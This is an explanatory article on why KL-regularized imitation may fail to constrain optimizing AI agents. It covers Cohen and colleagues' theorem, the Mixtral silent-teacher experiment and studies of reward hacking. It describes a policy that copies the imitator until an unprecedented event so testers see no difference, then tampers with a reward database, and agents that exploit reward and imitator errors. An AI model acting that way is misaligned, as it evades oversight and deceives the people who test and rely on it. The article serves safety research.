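The inequality behind the guarantee also holds for every model on the list, whether or not that model is true. So a policy could copy the tampering model in every action once the database opens, and its total KL divergence from the imitator would be at most 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues build their theorem on such pairs of models, in which one behaves like the other until an unprecedented event and then pursues near-optimal reward.

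### Whether language models share the problem

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that neural language models do not keep an explicit list of weighted hypotheses. They argue that the comparison is still fair because these models learn by minimizing KL(data-generating process||model), which is the right objective from a Bayesian perspective. But that objective determines what a perfect model would predict only in situations that the data cover. In other situations, the network might be more or less cautious than a Bayes mixture.

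Training discourages a model from assigning zero probability to an action, because the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever came next, which is infinite if that probability was zero. But training hardly distinguishes one small probability from another. If a model lowers its probability of a threat from one in a million to one in a billion, and no threat ever appears in the data, its loss falls by about a millionth of a nat per email. The same change raises an optimizer's KL penalty for making a threat from 13.8 to 20.7 nats. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the small probabilities that matter most to the safety argument.

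The architecture has a similar effect. A language model computes a score z_i for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A softmax gives every token some probability, apart from rounding, because e raised to any finite power is positive. But a token that scores 100 points below its rival is e^100 times less probable, and few KL limits would be as high as 100 nats. Safety depends on how small the probabilities of dangerous acts are, and developers have no easy way to find that out.

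*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why it is hard to measure very small probabilities by sampling. If developers draw n samples and a behavior has a probability well below 1/n, they will almost always observe it zero times, whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Making the behavior certain would require a KL divergence of at least 23 nats in the first case and 46 in the second, so developers could not use an ordinary test to determine whether a limit of 30 nats was safe. The paper studies models that always output their most probable token, with the randomness coming from the inputs. It therefore estimates how often a rare prompt triggers a given token, which is slightly different from how much probability an imitator gives to a rare act.

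Researchers have since looked for better methods. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event methods to text generation, which it treats as a random process where the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, for example, one could find a score that a tenth of inputs exceed, then a higher score that a tenth of those exceed, and continue for nine levels. The paper also proposes a way to grade estimates that span many orders of magnitude, because an underestimate can miss a real failure and an overestimate wastes auditors' time. For a KL budget, the underestimate is the dangerous error, because it makes the forbidden act seem to use more of the budget than it does.

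*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes part of the problem to training on average loss, which leaves models prone to very undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs. It adds that improbable events can become eventual certainties when a model is used at large scale. If an assistant sends a billion emails, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a threat, it will probably send at least one threat, even without an optimizer. None of this work measures how much probability a language model gives to acts its human demonstrators would never take.

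An experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides some evidence. With a KL limit of 10 nats, an agent playing a teacher could answer many of a student's remarks with silence. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they find it implausible that teachers behave this way in even that share of the conversations collected for training. If they are right, the language model gives repeated silence more weight than people do. But they guessed at the share without counting, and the model may have learned blank replies from badly formatted transcripts.

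*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect language models to produce things absent from their data. Its argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could infer from other facts. If many such facts appear only once in the training data, the Good–Turing estimate implies that many more do not appear at all. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies, so it must give new statements, in total, about as much probability as the unseen facts have. But it cannot distinguish the true new statements from the many plausible false ones, so it will generate falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once, even if its training data contain no errors.

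An imitator has the same difficulty with actions, because it can estimate how often the clerks will do something new but not what they will do. But Kalai and Vempala also say that their argument gives no statistical reason to expect errors on systematic matters such as arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The clerks' refusal to blackmail customers might also be a rule that the imitator can learn.

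### What good generalization can rule out

Anyone who has worked with these clerks for a week could predict that they won't threaten to publish a customer's address. She doesn't need a million emails to predict this, because she isn't estimating the rate of threats in isolation. Laplace's rule treats threats as unrelated to everything else in the emails, but a good predictive model would connect them with much of it. Suppose that clerks capable of threats would also be rude in one email out of ten. A thousand polite emails would then multiply the weight of the hypothesis that these clerks are capable of threats by 0.9^1,000, or about 10^−46. This would increase the KL divergence from making a threat by 105 nats. The divergence would then grow in proportion to the length of the record rather than the logarithm of its length.

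Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe the same effect in Bayesian imitators. If half of the models confidently predict one action and the other half confidently predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. Twenty such observations could reduce the combined weight of the other models, relative to that of the true model, by a factor of a million. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which one model's predictions depart from the true model's at the first step, another's at the second, and so on. The imitator then rejects the wrong models one at a time, so the weight of the true model rises very slowly.

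The objection is probably right about threats. The clerks have had a million opportunities to send one, and people who threaten customers tend to be unpleasant in other ways too. The objection is much weaker for tampering with the database. Courteous clerks might or might not raise their own scores if they could. Two models that differ only on this point predict exactly the same emails, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other. In a neural network, the architecture, the training procedure and everything learned from other text serve as the prior.

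Language models may correctly infer how people would act in situations that the training data don't contain. People often infer honesty in one setting from honesty in another, and a language model has read a lot about how office workers treat their employers' records. But log loss on the training data doesn't test this inference. Safety also requires the model to give tampering an unusually low probability. For ordinary prediction, it hardly matters whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, since the model is right to expect honesty either way. But an optimizer allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from the model can tamper with certainty if the probability is one in a thousand, and with a probability of up to about 52% if it is one in a billion.

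A language model also learns from many people besides the clerks. Its training text includes blackmail notes from crime novels and news reports of real ones, so it gives threats some probability. It has to infer from the context who is writing, and a threat is improbable only while the writer still seems to be a clerk. The optimized policy can start with an out-of-character sentence, which can change that inference and make a threat more probable.

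## The theorem that near-optimal behavior can be cheap in KL

The odds of 1,000 to 1 against the tampering model were an assumption. Cohen and colleagues instead study an imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, and calculate the minimum weight it must give to models that imitate humans until something new happens and then pursue reward. This minimum depends on how much code the switch takes, and hardly at all on how long the humans have behaved well.

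### Programs as hypotheses

A Bayes mixture needs a list of candidate models and a prior weight for each. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to get both. The list contains every computer program that makes predictions, including programs that use random bits. A program ℓ bits long gets the prior weight 2^(−ℓ). Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with this list and this prior.

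If some program on the list predicts the clerks correctly, the guarantee for Bayes mixtures applies, and its constant depends on the length of the shortest such program. If that program takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the imitator's divergences from the clerks add up to at most 5.5 million nats over an unlimited number of emails.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the results of a million coin flips almost always need a program about as long as the sequence of results.

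An event E is a set of possible histories, and it happens when the history so far belongs to the set. Its complexity, K(E), is the length of the shortest program that determines whether a history is in E. Cohen and colleagues give the example that the next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House. For the company's assistant, E might be that the score database has just accepted its password. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened earlier in the history.

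### A twin for every model

Let U be a function that scores each complete history between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues call it a utility function, but here it serves as the proxy reward, such as the average mark from customers divided by ten. Let V* be the highest expected score that any policy could get from now on, and let v be a target just below V*.

Take any program s on the list, perhaps an excellent model of the clerks, and write a second program s′ that first checks whether E has happened. If it hasn't, s′ runs s. If it has, s′ searches through possible policies until it finds one whose expected score exceeds v, and then follows that policy. Call s′ the twin of s. It contains all of s, and its extra length is at most

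Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the score, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event. The constant d covers the fixed parts of the program, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

K(vξ(h)) is harder to interpret. It is the complexity of the product of the target v and ξ(h), the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The search can only estimate expected scores before they are divided by ξ(h), so it needs this product as its threshold for stopping. Most numbers have no short description, but v can be any number below V*, and Cohen and colleagues suggest choosing it to make the product simple, which may reduce the reward. Rounding the product down to seven binary digits after the leading 1 loses less than 1% of the reward. The program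 must also record how small the product is, which takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the history's length. A search that stopped after a fixed amount of computation would seem to avoid even this, since any large enough round number would do as the limit.

Since s′ is at most Δ bits longer than s, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. Like the honest and tampering models, the two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier emails don't change the ratio of their weights, however many there are. When E happens, s′ still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.

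The same holds for every other program on the list and its twin. The weights of all the programs add up to one, so the twins together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). From this moment they also behave identically, because they all run the same search. If π is the policy that the search finds, then for every possible sequence of future actions

ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π(actions)

The probability of any sequence under π is therefore at most 2^Δ times its probability under the imitator. KL(π||ξ) is the average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so it is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. So however well the clerks behaved, some policy with an expected score above v has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, which is Theorem 1.

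Cohen and colleagues write the limit in their 2024 preprint as Δ/log 2, which equals Δ bits if the logarithm is base 2. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.44Δ nats, which is a valid limit but about twice as large as the proof requires.

Using all the twins makes the bound much tighter. The twin of the best model of the clerks might have very little weight, because the imitator's weight may still be spread over several models. But every model has a twin, and the twins all make the same predictions about what happens after E, so this spread adds nothing to the divergence.

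The limit also covers everything the policy does afterwards, however long it runs. The policy's first few optimizing actions account for most of the divergence because the imitator assigns them low probability. These actions are also evidence for the twins, so the imitator gives the twins more weight and starts to predict the policy's later actions.

### How many nats the switch takes

No general method can compute K, so any figure for Δ is only illustrative. Suppose Δ is 40 bits. The twins then have at least one part in 1.1 trillion of the imitator's weight, and the policy diverges from the imitator by at most 27.7 nats. Over 10,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each, that averages less than 0.000003 nats per token.

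But a search tree and Bayes' rule are very unlikely to fit into 40 bits, which is only five bytes, so the next table includes much larger values. Its last column shows how often the policy can switch to optimizing within a total budget of 10 nats. A policy that switches with probability α, and otherwise copies the imitator, has a divergence of at most α times that of a policy that always optimizes.

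| Assumed Δ | Largest total divergence needed | Average per token over 10 million tokens | Chance of switching that 10 nats always allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 nats | 0.0000007 nats | 100% |
| 40 bits | 27.7 nats | 0.0000028 nats | 36% |
| 1,000 bits | 693 nats | 0.000069 nats | 1.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 6,931 nats | 0.00069 nats | 0.14% |

If Δ is in the thousands of bits, Theorem 1 alone does not show that a 10-nat lifetime budget is dangerous, although a 1.4% chance of catastrophe is still high. The theorem is much more worrying for per-token limits. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100,000 nats over 10 million tokens, which is enough for any Δ up to about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes of code. Cohen and colleagues therefore make an exception for "a fairly tight lifetime KL constraint".

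The theorem also limits how much good generalization can help. If clerks capable of threats would be rude in one email out of ten, the evidence of a million polite emails would by itself put a threat about 105,000 nats away from the imitator. But that evidence doesn't count at all against a twin that is just as polite until E and makes threats afterwards. If threats earn near-maximal reward, then after E the policy can make them with a divergence of at most 0.69Δ nats, or 693 nats when Δ is 1,000 bits.

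If the agent can work out how to earn reward in a new situation, a good imitator should arguably be able to predict how the clerks would behave there. Theorem 1 is compatible with that, because the imitator can assign overwhelming probability to ordinary, honest conduct after E and still leave 2^(−Δ) for the twins.

### Why more data barely helps

A longer record brings the imitator closer to the clerks, but it doesn't necessarily justify a larger KL budget. The proof uses the record only in requiring that E has not happened in it. Apart from the slow growth in K(vξ(h)), more data can raise the limit only by including more of the simple events, so that the events still unprecedented have a larger K(E). Cohen and colleagues ask the reader to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month of their life with the simplest one of their second month of life. The recent one takes longer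 to describe, though probably not by much.

The event E can be the history reaching a certain length, such as when the number of emails first reaches a particular power of two. Such an event always occurs before the record doubles in length. To specify it, a program needs only the exponent, which is 20 for about a million emails and 40 for about a trillion. In a standard encoding, 40 takes one or two bits more than 20, so multiplying the data by a million adds only about one nat to the length of the event's description. Under Laplace's rule with a uniform prior, the same increase in data added 13.8 nats to the divergence from making a threat in the next email.

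Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues generalizes this. It concerns the simplest event that has never happened before but will happen at some point in the future. As the history gets longer, the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm.

The reason is a version of an old paradox about numbers too complicated to describe. Suppose the complexity always stayed at or above some computable function f that grows without bound. Then every moment from the first one at which f reaches a million would need at least a million bits to describe. But "the first moment at which f reaches a million" describes that first moment in only a few dozen bits plus the code for f. If that code is long, replacing a million with a large enough number produces the same contradiction.

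Proposition 2 doesn't imply that the simple event will come soon. Ten to the power of a googol is easy to describe, but no assistant will send that many emails. The powers of two are a better guide for a system with a limited working life, and they are enough to show how little a longer record adds. Cohen and colleagues also note that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time, even though their developers have enormous datasets.

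In one sense, a history can contain only a limited number of new moments. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) measures how new a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at that moment, with a shorter program meaning a newer moment. A program made of random bits has some chance of halting at any given moment. It can halt only once, so over the whole history these chances add up to at most one. Only about a million moments can therefore each have a chance of at least 2^(−20), however long the history is. In a history of a trillion steps, the average chance per moment is at most one in a trillion.

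Under Ebtekar and Cohen's measure, E also need not be strictly unprecedented. "The thousandth time that a customer mentions a lawyer" picks out a single moment, just as "the first time" does. It requires a program that recognizes mentions of lawyers and counts to 1,000. In their encoding, the number 1,000 adds about 17 bits, or 11.5 nats.

A Solomonoff inductor can therefore become confident about the near future long before it becomes confident about the whole future. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an earlier result about an agent that has never observed a negative reward. Its confidence that no future reward will ever be negative may converge more slowly than any computable function, but it usually becomes confident about the next few rewards much earlier. Likewise, an imitator may be almost sure that the clerks will behave tomorrow, even if its confidence that they will always behave has hardly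 grown over the last million emails.

### Imitating until something new happens

A policy uses none of its KL budget while it copies the imitator, so an optimizer whose task isn't urgent can copy the imitator until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then start to optimize. By waiting, it forgoes only the extra reward it could have earned before the event.

Waiting for E adds nothing to the KL divergence if something other than the assistant causes E, since only the assistant's own actions count. E can therefore be a new year, a new product or the first email in Icelandic. If the assistant has to cause E itself, for instance by writing a word that no clerk has ever used, that departure from the imitator also adds to the divergence.

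E need not be connected to the harm. It could be a software fault that opens the score database, which is both a new event and an opportunity to tamper. But if the database has been open for years and every clerk has left it alone, E could also be the first email of 2030, because every honest model has a twin that stays honest only until then. The waiting policy and the imitator give identical answers until E happens, so testers would find no difference, however many answers they examined, unless their tests included E.

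### Does this apply to a real system?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify all of them. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make us wary of learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also consider computable imitators that approach Solomonoff induction as computing power increases. The KL constraint becomes weak for these too in the limit, but that doesn't establish how weak it is with any particular amount of computing power.

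Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent research suggesting that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction well. They draw only a conditional conclusion from it, and even if networks had a very similar simplicity bias, that might not be enough for Theorem 1 to apply. Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's length and ignores its running time. The twin's search through possible policies needs only a short program, but it could run for longer than the age of the universe. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot contain such a search.

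It could still give some probability to the actions that the search would recommend, particularly if they follow a simple pattern. The language model that Cohen and colleagues trained settled on silence, which is a very simple pattern, but they point out that it is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment therefore does not test the step in the theorem where a behavior is simple because a short program can find it by maximizing reward.

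Program length also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if it comes with an interpreter, so changing the language changes K by at most the interpreter's length, which can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a single instruction for "maximize reward", d would be tiny, but in one where optimizers were a million bits long, Theorem 1 would allow 693,000 nats and be of no practical interest.

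*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of programming language can matter for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward according to Solomonoff's prior. Without further assumptions about the language, Leike and Hutter cannot guarantee that AIXI succeeds even in all simple gambling problems or sequence-prediction tasks. For ordinary programming languages, Cohen and colleagues reasonably call d small, since a few pages of code can express a search and Bayes' rule. But a neural network's preferences among hypotheses come from its architecture and training, and there is no programming language in which to measure its d.

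Theorem 1 also proves only that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator. A perfect optimizer with a budget of at least Δ bits would find a policy that scores above v, because the policy in the theorem does. Training is a much weaker search. It changes a policy in response to reward that the policy has already received, so it is unlikely to produce a special plan for an event that never occurred in training, though a system that can plan might form one anyway. Cohen and colleagues concede in the abstract of the 2025 version that "systems today are too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely".

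Whether the policy is harmful depends on what near-maximal reward requires. Suppose the clerks average eight marks out of ten, and patient, honest service could raise that to 9.5. A policy that scores 9.4 may be an excellent assistant. But if only control of the database can produce ten out of ten forever, reaching a target close enough to the maximum requires tampering. Cohen and colleagues assume something like the second case and consider it fairly plausible that seizing control of the reward is the only way to keep it near its maximum permanently. Without that assumption, Theorem 1 shows only that KL regularization permits a great deal of optimization, which may or may not be dangerous.

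V* is also the best score according to the agent's own model of the world, which may be as unreliable as the imitator after an unprecedented event. Ebtekar and Cohen use this unreliability to discourage the agent from seeking novelty. They construct models of the environment, in much the same way as the twins, that agree with all past data but predict the worst possible reward forever after a new event. If the agent believes that rewards can fall to a large negative number, even a small weight on these models makes new situations unattractive. In Theorem 1 the score cannot fall below zero, so the same weight lowers the optimizer's expected score very little.

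None of this makes the imitator dangerous when it acts alone. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including Krueger's "Simplicity of Optimality Argument". Optimal behavior is also simple in Theorem 1, but this matters much less without an optimizer. If the twins have a trillionth of the weight when E happens, an assistant that samples its emails from the imitator has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of following them, while an optimizer allowed 28 nats of KL divergence can follow them every time.

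## How optimizers exploit errors in the imitator

Theorem 1 assumes an ideal imitator and an optimizer that can search every policy. To test whether a similar result holds for ordinary models, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher, with a hard limit on its KL divergence from a language model, and the agent learned to give blank replies.

### The teacher experiment

The language model was the base version of Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B, which only predicts text. It served as the imitator and also played a student. In a running transcript, the agent wrote the text after each "Teacher:" label, and Mixtral wrote the text after each "Student:" label.

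After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 from DistilBERT, a small model that rates how positive a text sounds. The agent's total reward was the sum over an episode, which ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Cheerful students may well be a sign of good teaching when teachers behave normally, but we wouldn't want a teacher to pursue cheerfulness regardless of the consequences.

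The agent adjusted Mixtral's predictions with a single trained layer. This layer took Mixtral's internal activations and the fraction of the episode remaining as input, and adjusted Mixtral's score for each of 32,000 possible tokens. An extra output set the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token. The program then searched for a blend of the adjusted and original probabilities whose KL divergence from Mixtral matched that amount. The fraction was 1/16 at the start of training, so an agent with a budget of 10 nats would diverge by about 0.6 nats on its first token. After the agent chose each token, the program subtracted ln[π(token)/β(token)] from the budget.

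Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10 nats, raising each budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimized because it collected much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore show how successfully optimized agents behave, but provide little evidence of how often training succeeds.

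### Why silence earned so much

If the student's reply was empty, DistilBERT gave it a neutral score of 0.5, half of what an enthusiastic reply could earn. But each episode had a fixed number of tokens, and empty exchanges used few of them, so more of them fit. If an ordinary exchange took 50 tokens and earned 1, and an empty one took 10 tokens and earned 0.5, silence would earn nearly 13 per episode, compared with about 5 for ordinary conversation.

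The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget early to leave the teacher's lines blank, and the student's lines went blank too. After that, further silence added almost nothing to the divergence, because a good predictor such as Mixtral assigns high probability to blank replies once a transcript already contains several. The same thing happens in the proof of Theorem 1. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges and again used budget essentially only once.

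With 10 nats, the agents could not make the spacing change or force every reply to be empty. They still used almost the whole budget to make empty replies more common, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens, twice the original length, with the same total budgets. For a 20-nat agent, this halved the average divergence from 0.078 to 0.039 nats per token. Blank replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a lower average might suggest conversations closer to Mixtral's. The extra length mostly added conversation after the switch, when silence was already the expected continuation.

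The researchers gave pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, and asked which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Pairing | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

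GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge even in 2024, and Cohen and colleagues report no human ratings to check it against. The margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points imply about 300 comparisons per pairing. They cover chance differences between transcripts but not between training runs, and only three agents remained at each budget. Still, a weak judge is enough to detect that a teacher who ignores the student is doing badly. The judge's quality matters more for the 10-nat agents, whose transcripts mix blank replies with ordinary ones.

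### Further from teachers than from the model of teachers

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent was not just exaggerating a human habit, as it would have been if real teachers often answered students with silence. Suppose an agent gives repeated blank replies in every conversation, and a fraction q of the teachers in the recorded conversations do so. By the data-processing inequality, the agent's KL divergence from those teachers is at least ln(1/q), which exceeds 10 nats if q is below about 1 in 22,000.

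Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this many teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's KL divergence is more than 10 nats from real teachers but at most 10 nats from Mixtral. The difference between the two divergences is the imitation error, E_π[ln(β/τ)], which is large because the optimizer has moved to behavior whose probability Mixtral overestimates.

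But the threshold of 1 in 22,000 applies only to an agent that behaves this way in every conversation. If a 10-nat agent did so in nine conversations out of ten, q would have to be below 1 in 96,000 to prove the same thing, and if it did so in half of them, below 1 in 1.9 billion. The conclusion may well still hold, because an agent that leaves only some of its replies blank could still produce several blanks in nearly every conversation. The 20-nat agents were more consistently silent, but e^20 is about 485 million, so the comparison with their full budget works only if blank replies are far rarer among teachers.

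Mistral has not published Mixtral's training data, so nobody outside the company can count the blank replies in it. If Mixtral learned to give blank replies from badly formatted transcripts, it might be a good model of the data but a poor model of teachers. The safety argument would still fail in the same way, because developers trust the people, not the formatting of the transcripts.

### How much of the theory this supports

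The experiment shows most clearly that an optimizer can find an improbable behavior in an imitator and make it common within a fixed KL budget. It also supports the claim that imitators assign some probability to things their demonstrators would never do, insofar as one accepts the guess about real teachers.

Cohen and colleagues also take the result as evidence that imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior. Silence is simple, but they did not compare it with an equally rare behavior that was complicated, so it may have been available for some other reason. The experiment also does not test whether optimal behavior is simple, since silence would be just as simple under a reward that punished it. The agents started to fall silent in the first few replies of an ordinary conversation, without an unprecedented event to prompt them.

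Errors in the reward and the simulated student also contributed to the exploit. DistilBERT gave half marks to empty text, an error that could do harm even with a perfect imitator. A real student who got a blank reply would probably ask whether the teacher was still there, and silence from the teacher would then have earned less reward. The exploit needed an imitator that gave silence too much probability, a simulated student that didn't question the silence, and a reward that was too high for empty text.

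### Imitators that are too confident

Mixtral apparently gave too much probability to something teachers would not do. An imitator can also give far too little probability to sensible actions in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied this second error in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). In that setting, the KL penalty is meant to help the robot learn quickly from a few demonstrations.

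A robot's action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces on its joints. For each situation, the imitator usually predicts a normal distribution with a mean μ_β and a variance σ_β². If the optimized policy also uses a normal distribution, the divergence for one quantity is

KL(π||β) = ln(σ_β/σ_π) + [σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_β)²] / (2σ_β²) − 1/2

The problem comes from the KL term that divides the squared difference between the means by twice the imitator's variance, σ_β². If the policy's mean differs from the imitator's by 0.2, this term is 2 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 20 nats when it is 0.001. Its gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ_β², so when the variance is small enough, the KL penalty outweighs the reward during training.

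This would do no harm if the imitator were confident only where it was right. But maximum-likelihood training, the usual method, only fits the imitator to the recorded actions and doesn't require it to be uncertain elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues trained imitators on demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door. The predicted variance was small near the recorded movements and fell almost to zero away from them, so the imitators were most confident where they had the least data. The KL penalty then pulled the robot toward poor guesses in situations that no expert had demonstrated.

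To isolate the effect of the variance, researchers fixed an imitator's mean actions, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the robots learned more slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

The obvious repairs did not work well. Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers finite, but the imitator is still at least as certain in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. A bonus for spread-out predictions produced odd, isolated regions of uncertainty. Neither averaging several networks nor switching to a Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails make the gradient grow more slowly, fully prevented the collapse.

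Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar situations. Its uncertainty grows as a situation becomes less like the recorded ones. With 25 demonstrations of opening the door, a robot tied to this imitator reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions, while the best earlier method needed four times as many. In another test, the imitators had the same mean actions and differed only in their variances. Robots tied to the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 20% for robots tied to conventional estimates of uncertainty. The extra computation was tolerable, with a round of training on 15,000 recorded actions taking 47 seconds instead of 12.

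This is a persuasive way to repair learning, but it has an awkward consequence for safety. Where the experts left no data, the Gaussian process lets a policy change its behavior with little increase in KL divergence. If the process's variance in an unfamiliar situation rises to 1, shifting the mean by 0.2 adds only 0.02 nats. A robot hand needs this freedom to find its own way to a door handle. But the company's assistant is also in a situation without expert data when a software fault first gives it access to the score database, and an imitator with well-calibrated uncertainty would leave it free to tamper with the database.

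An overconfident imitator is no safer in that situation, because more confidence makes the KL limit stricter without making the imitator's prediction any better. The limit will hold the assistant to whatever the imitator is certain clerks would do, whether that is honestly leaving the scores alone or something foolish.

The same difficulty can arise in language models. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes models that plan a path one step at a time. When the base model gives a valid next step a low probability, a KL penalty prevents training from raising that probability very far. The penalty preserves the variety of a capable base model's answers, but it can prevent a weak base model from learning useful steps.

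### The comparison with adversarial examples

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but which the classifier gets wrong. The attacker may change each pixel only by a small amount, ε, and searches within that limit for the change that does the most damage. The two searches have the same form:

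- The attacker maximizes the classifier's error on an image x′, subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε.
- The optimizer maximizes the reward of a policy π, subject to KL(π||β) ≤ B.

Developers can infer little about what such a search will find from performance on ordinary cases. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with standard training that might be 95% accurate on ordinary images and 0% accurate under attack. Similarly, a low training loss is evidence that the imitator does well on ordinary cases, but it is only weak evidence about the cases an optimizer will find.

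*Ironing out the squiggles*, a LessWrong essay, applies this to systems that evaluate an AI's actions. An evaluator that is nearly always right on natural inputs isn't safe when it guides an enormous search for unnatural ones. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* attributes reward hacking to training a main system against a learned helper, because the helper's errors can earn the main system reward. It considers imitation learning less risky, because an imitator only has to match a dataset. That advantage is largely lost when developers train a second policy for reward and use the imitator to restrain it, because the second policy benefits from the imitator's errors.

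The imitator is more exposed than the image classifier partly because the KL limit is centered on the imitator, a learned model whose errors change which policies the optimizer may choose. An attack on a classifier, by contrast, starts from a real image and has an exact limit on pixel changes. Errors in the reward are more like the classifier's mistakes, because they determine which permitted policy looks best.

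In other ways, the comparison is too pessimistic. People cannot see most adversarial changes to an image, but anyone reading the teacher's transcripts would notice the silence. An attacker with access to a classifier can calculate which pixels to change, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning may never try a sufficiently rare action.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges, provides some evidence of this. Fine-tuning on examples that included hacks made a small language model prone to hacking in later reinforcement learning. With the hacks removed from the examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. Making an act a thousand times rarer in the imitator strengthens a KL limit only slightly, but it can keep an optimizer from finding the act by chance. An optimizer that could plan the act without first stumbling on it would get around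 this protection.

The standard defense for classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and train on them. In figures from Pang and colleagues, this raises accuracy under attack to 50% but lowers accuracy on ordinary images to 85%. Developers could similarly let an optimizer exploit an imitator, ask people which of the resulting acts no demonstrator would perform, and retrain the imitator to make those acts less probable. But a reader commenting on *Ironing out the squiggles* pointed out that adversarial training requires a description of the attacks to defend against. Small changes to pixels are easy to describe, but describing everything a superhuman optimizer might do is very hard.

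### Newer experiments

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the teacher experiment with a stronger model and a hard KL budget. The 2025 conference version by Cohen and colleagues again relies on fine-tuning a single language model, and the 2026 follow-up by Ebtekar and Cohen is theoretical. The closest evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking, which use KL penalties.

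*ARMOR* (2026), a study of instability in reinforcement learning, describes a mechanism that would explain the silent teacher. KL(π||β) penalizes a policy for producing outputs that are improbable under the reference model, but not for abandoning most of what the reference model would do. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with only a small KL penalty if the reference model already contains them. The experiments used the best recent version of the policy itself as the reference, so they do not test a model of human behavior.

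In a small-scale experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, plain gradient descent raised the share of hacks from 5% to 100% and reduced accuracy from 93% to zero. If a model already gives one kind of answer 5% of the time, making it give that kind every time requires a KL divergence of only about 3 nats per answer.

Larger models learned to hack despite a KL penalty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these included versions of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS with up to 120 billion parameters, working on programming-contest problems.

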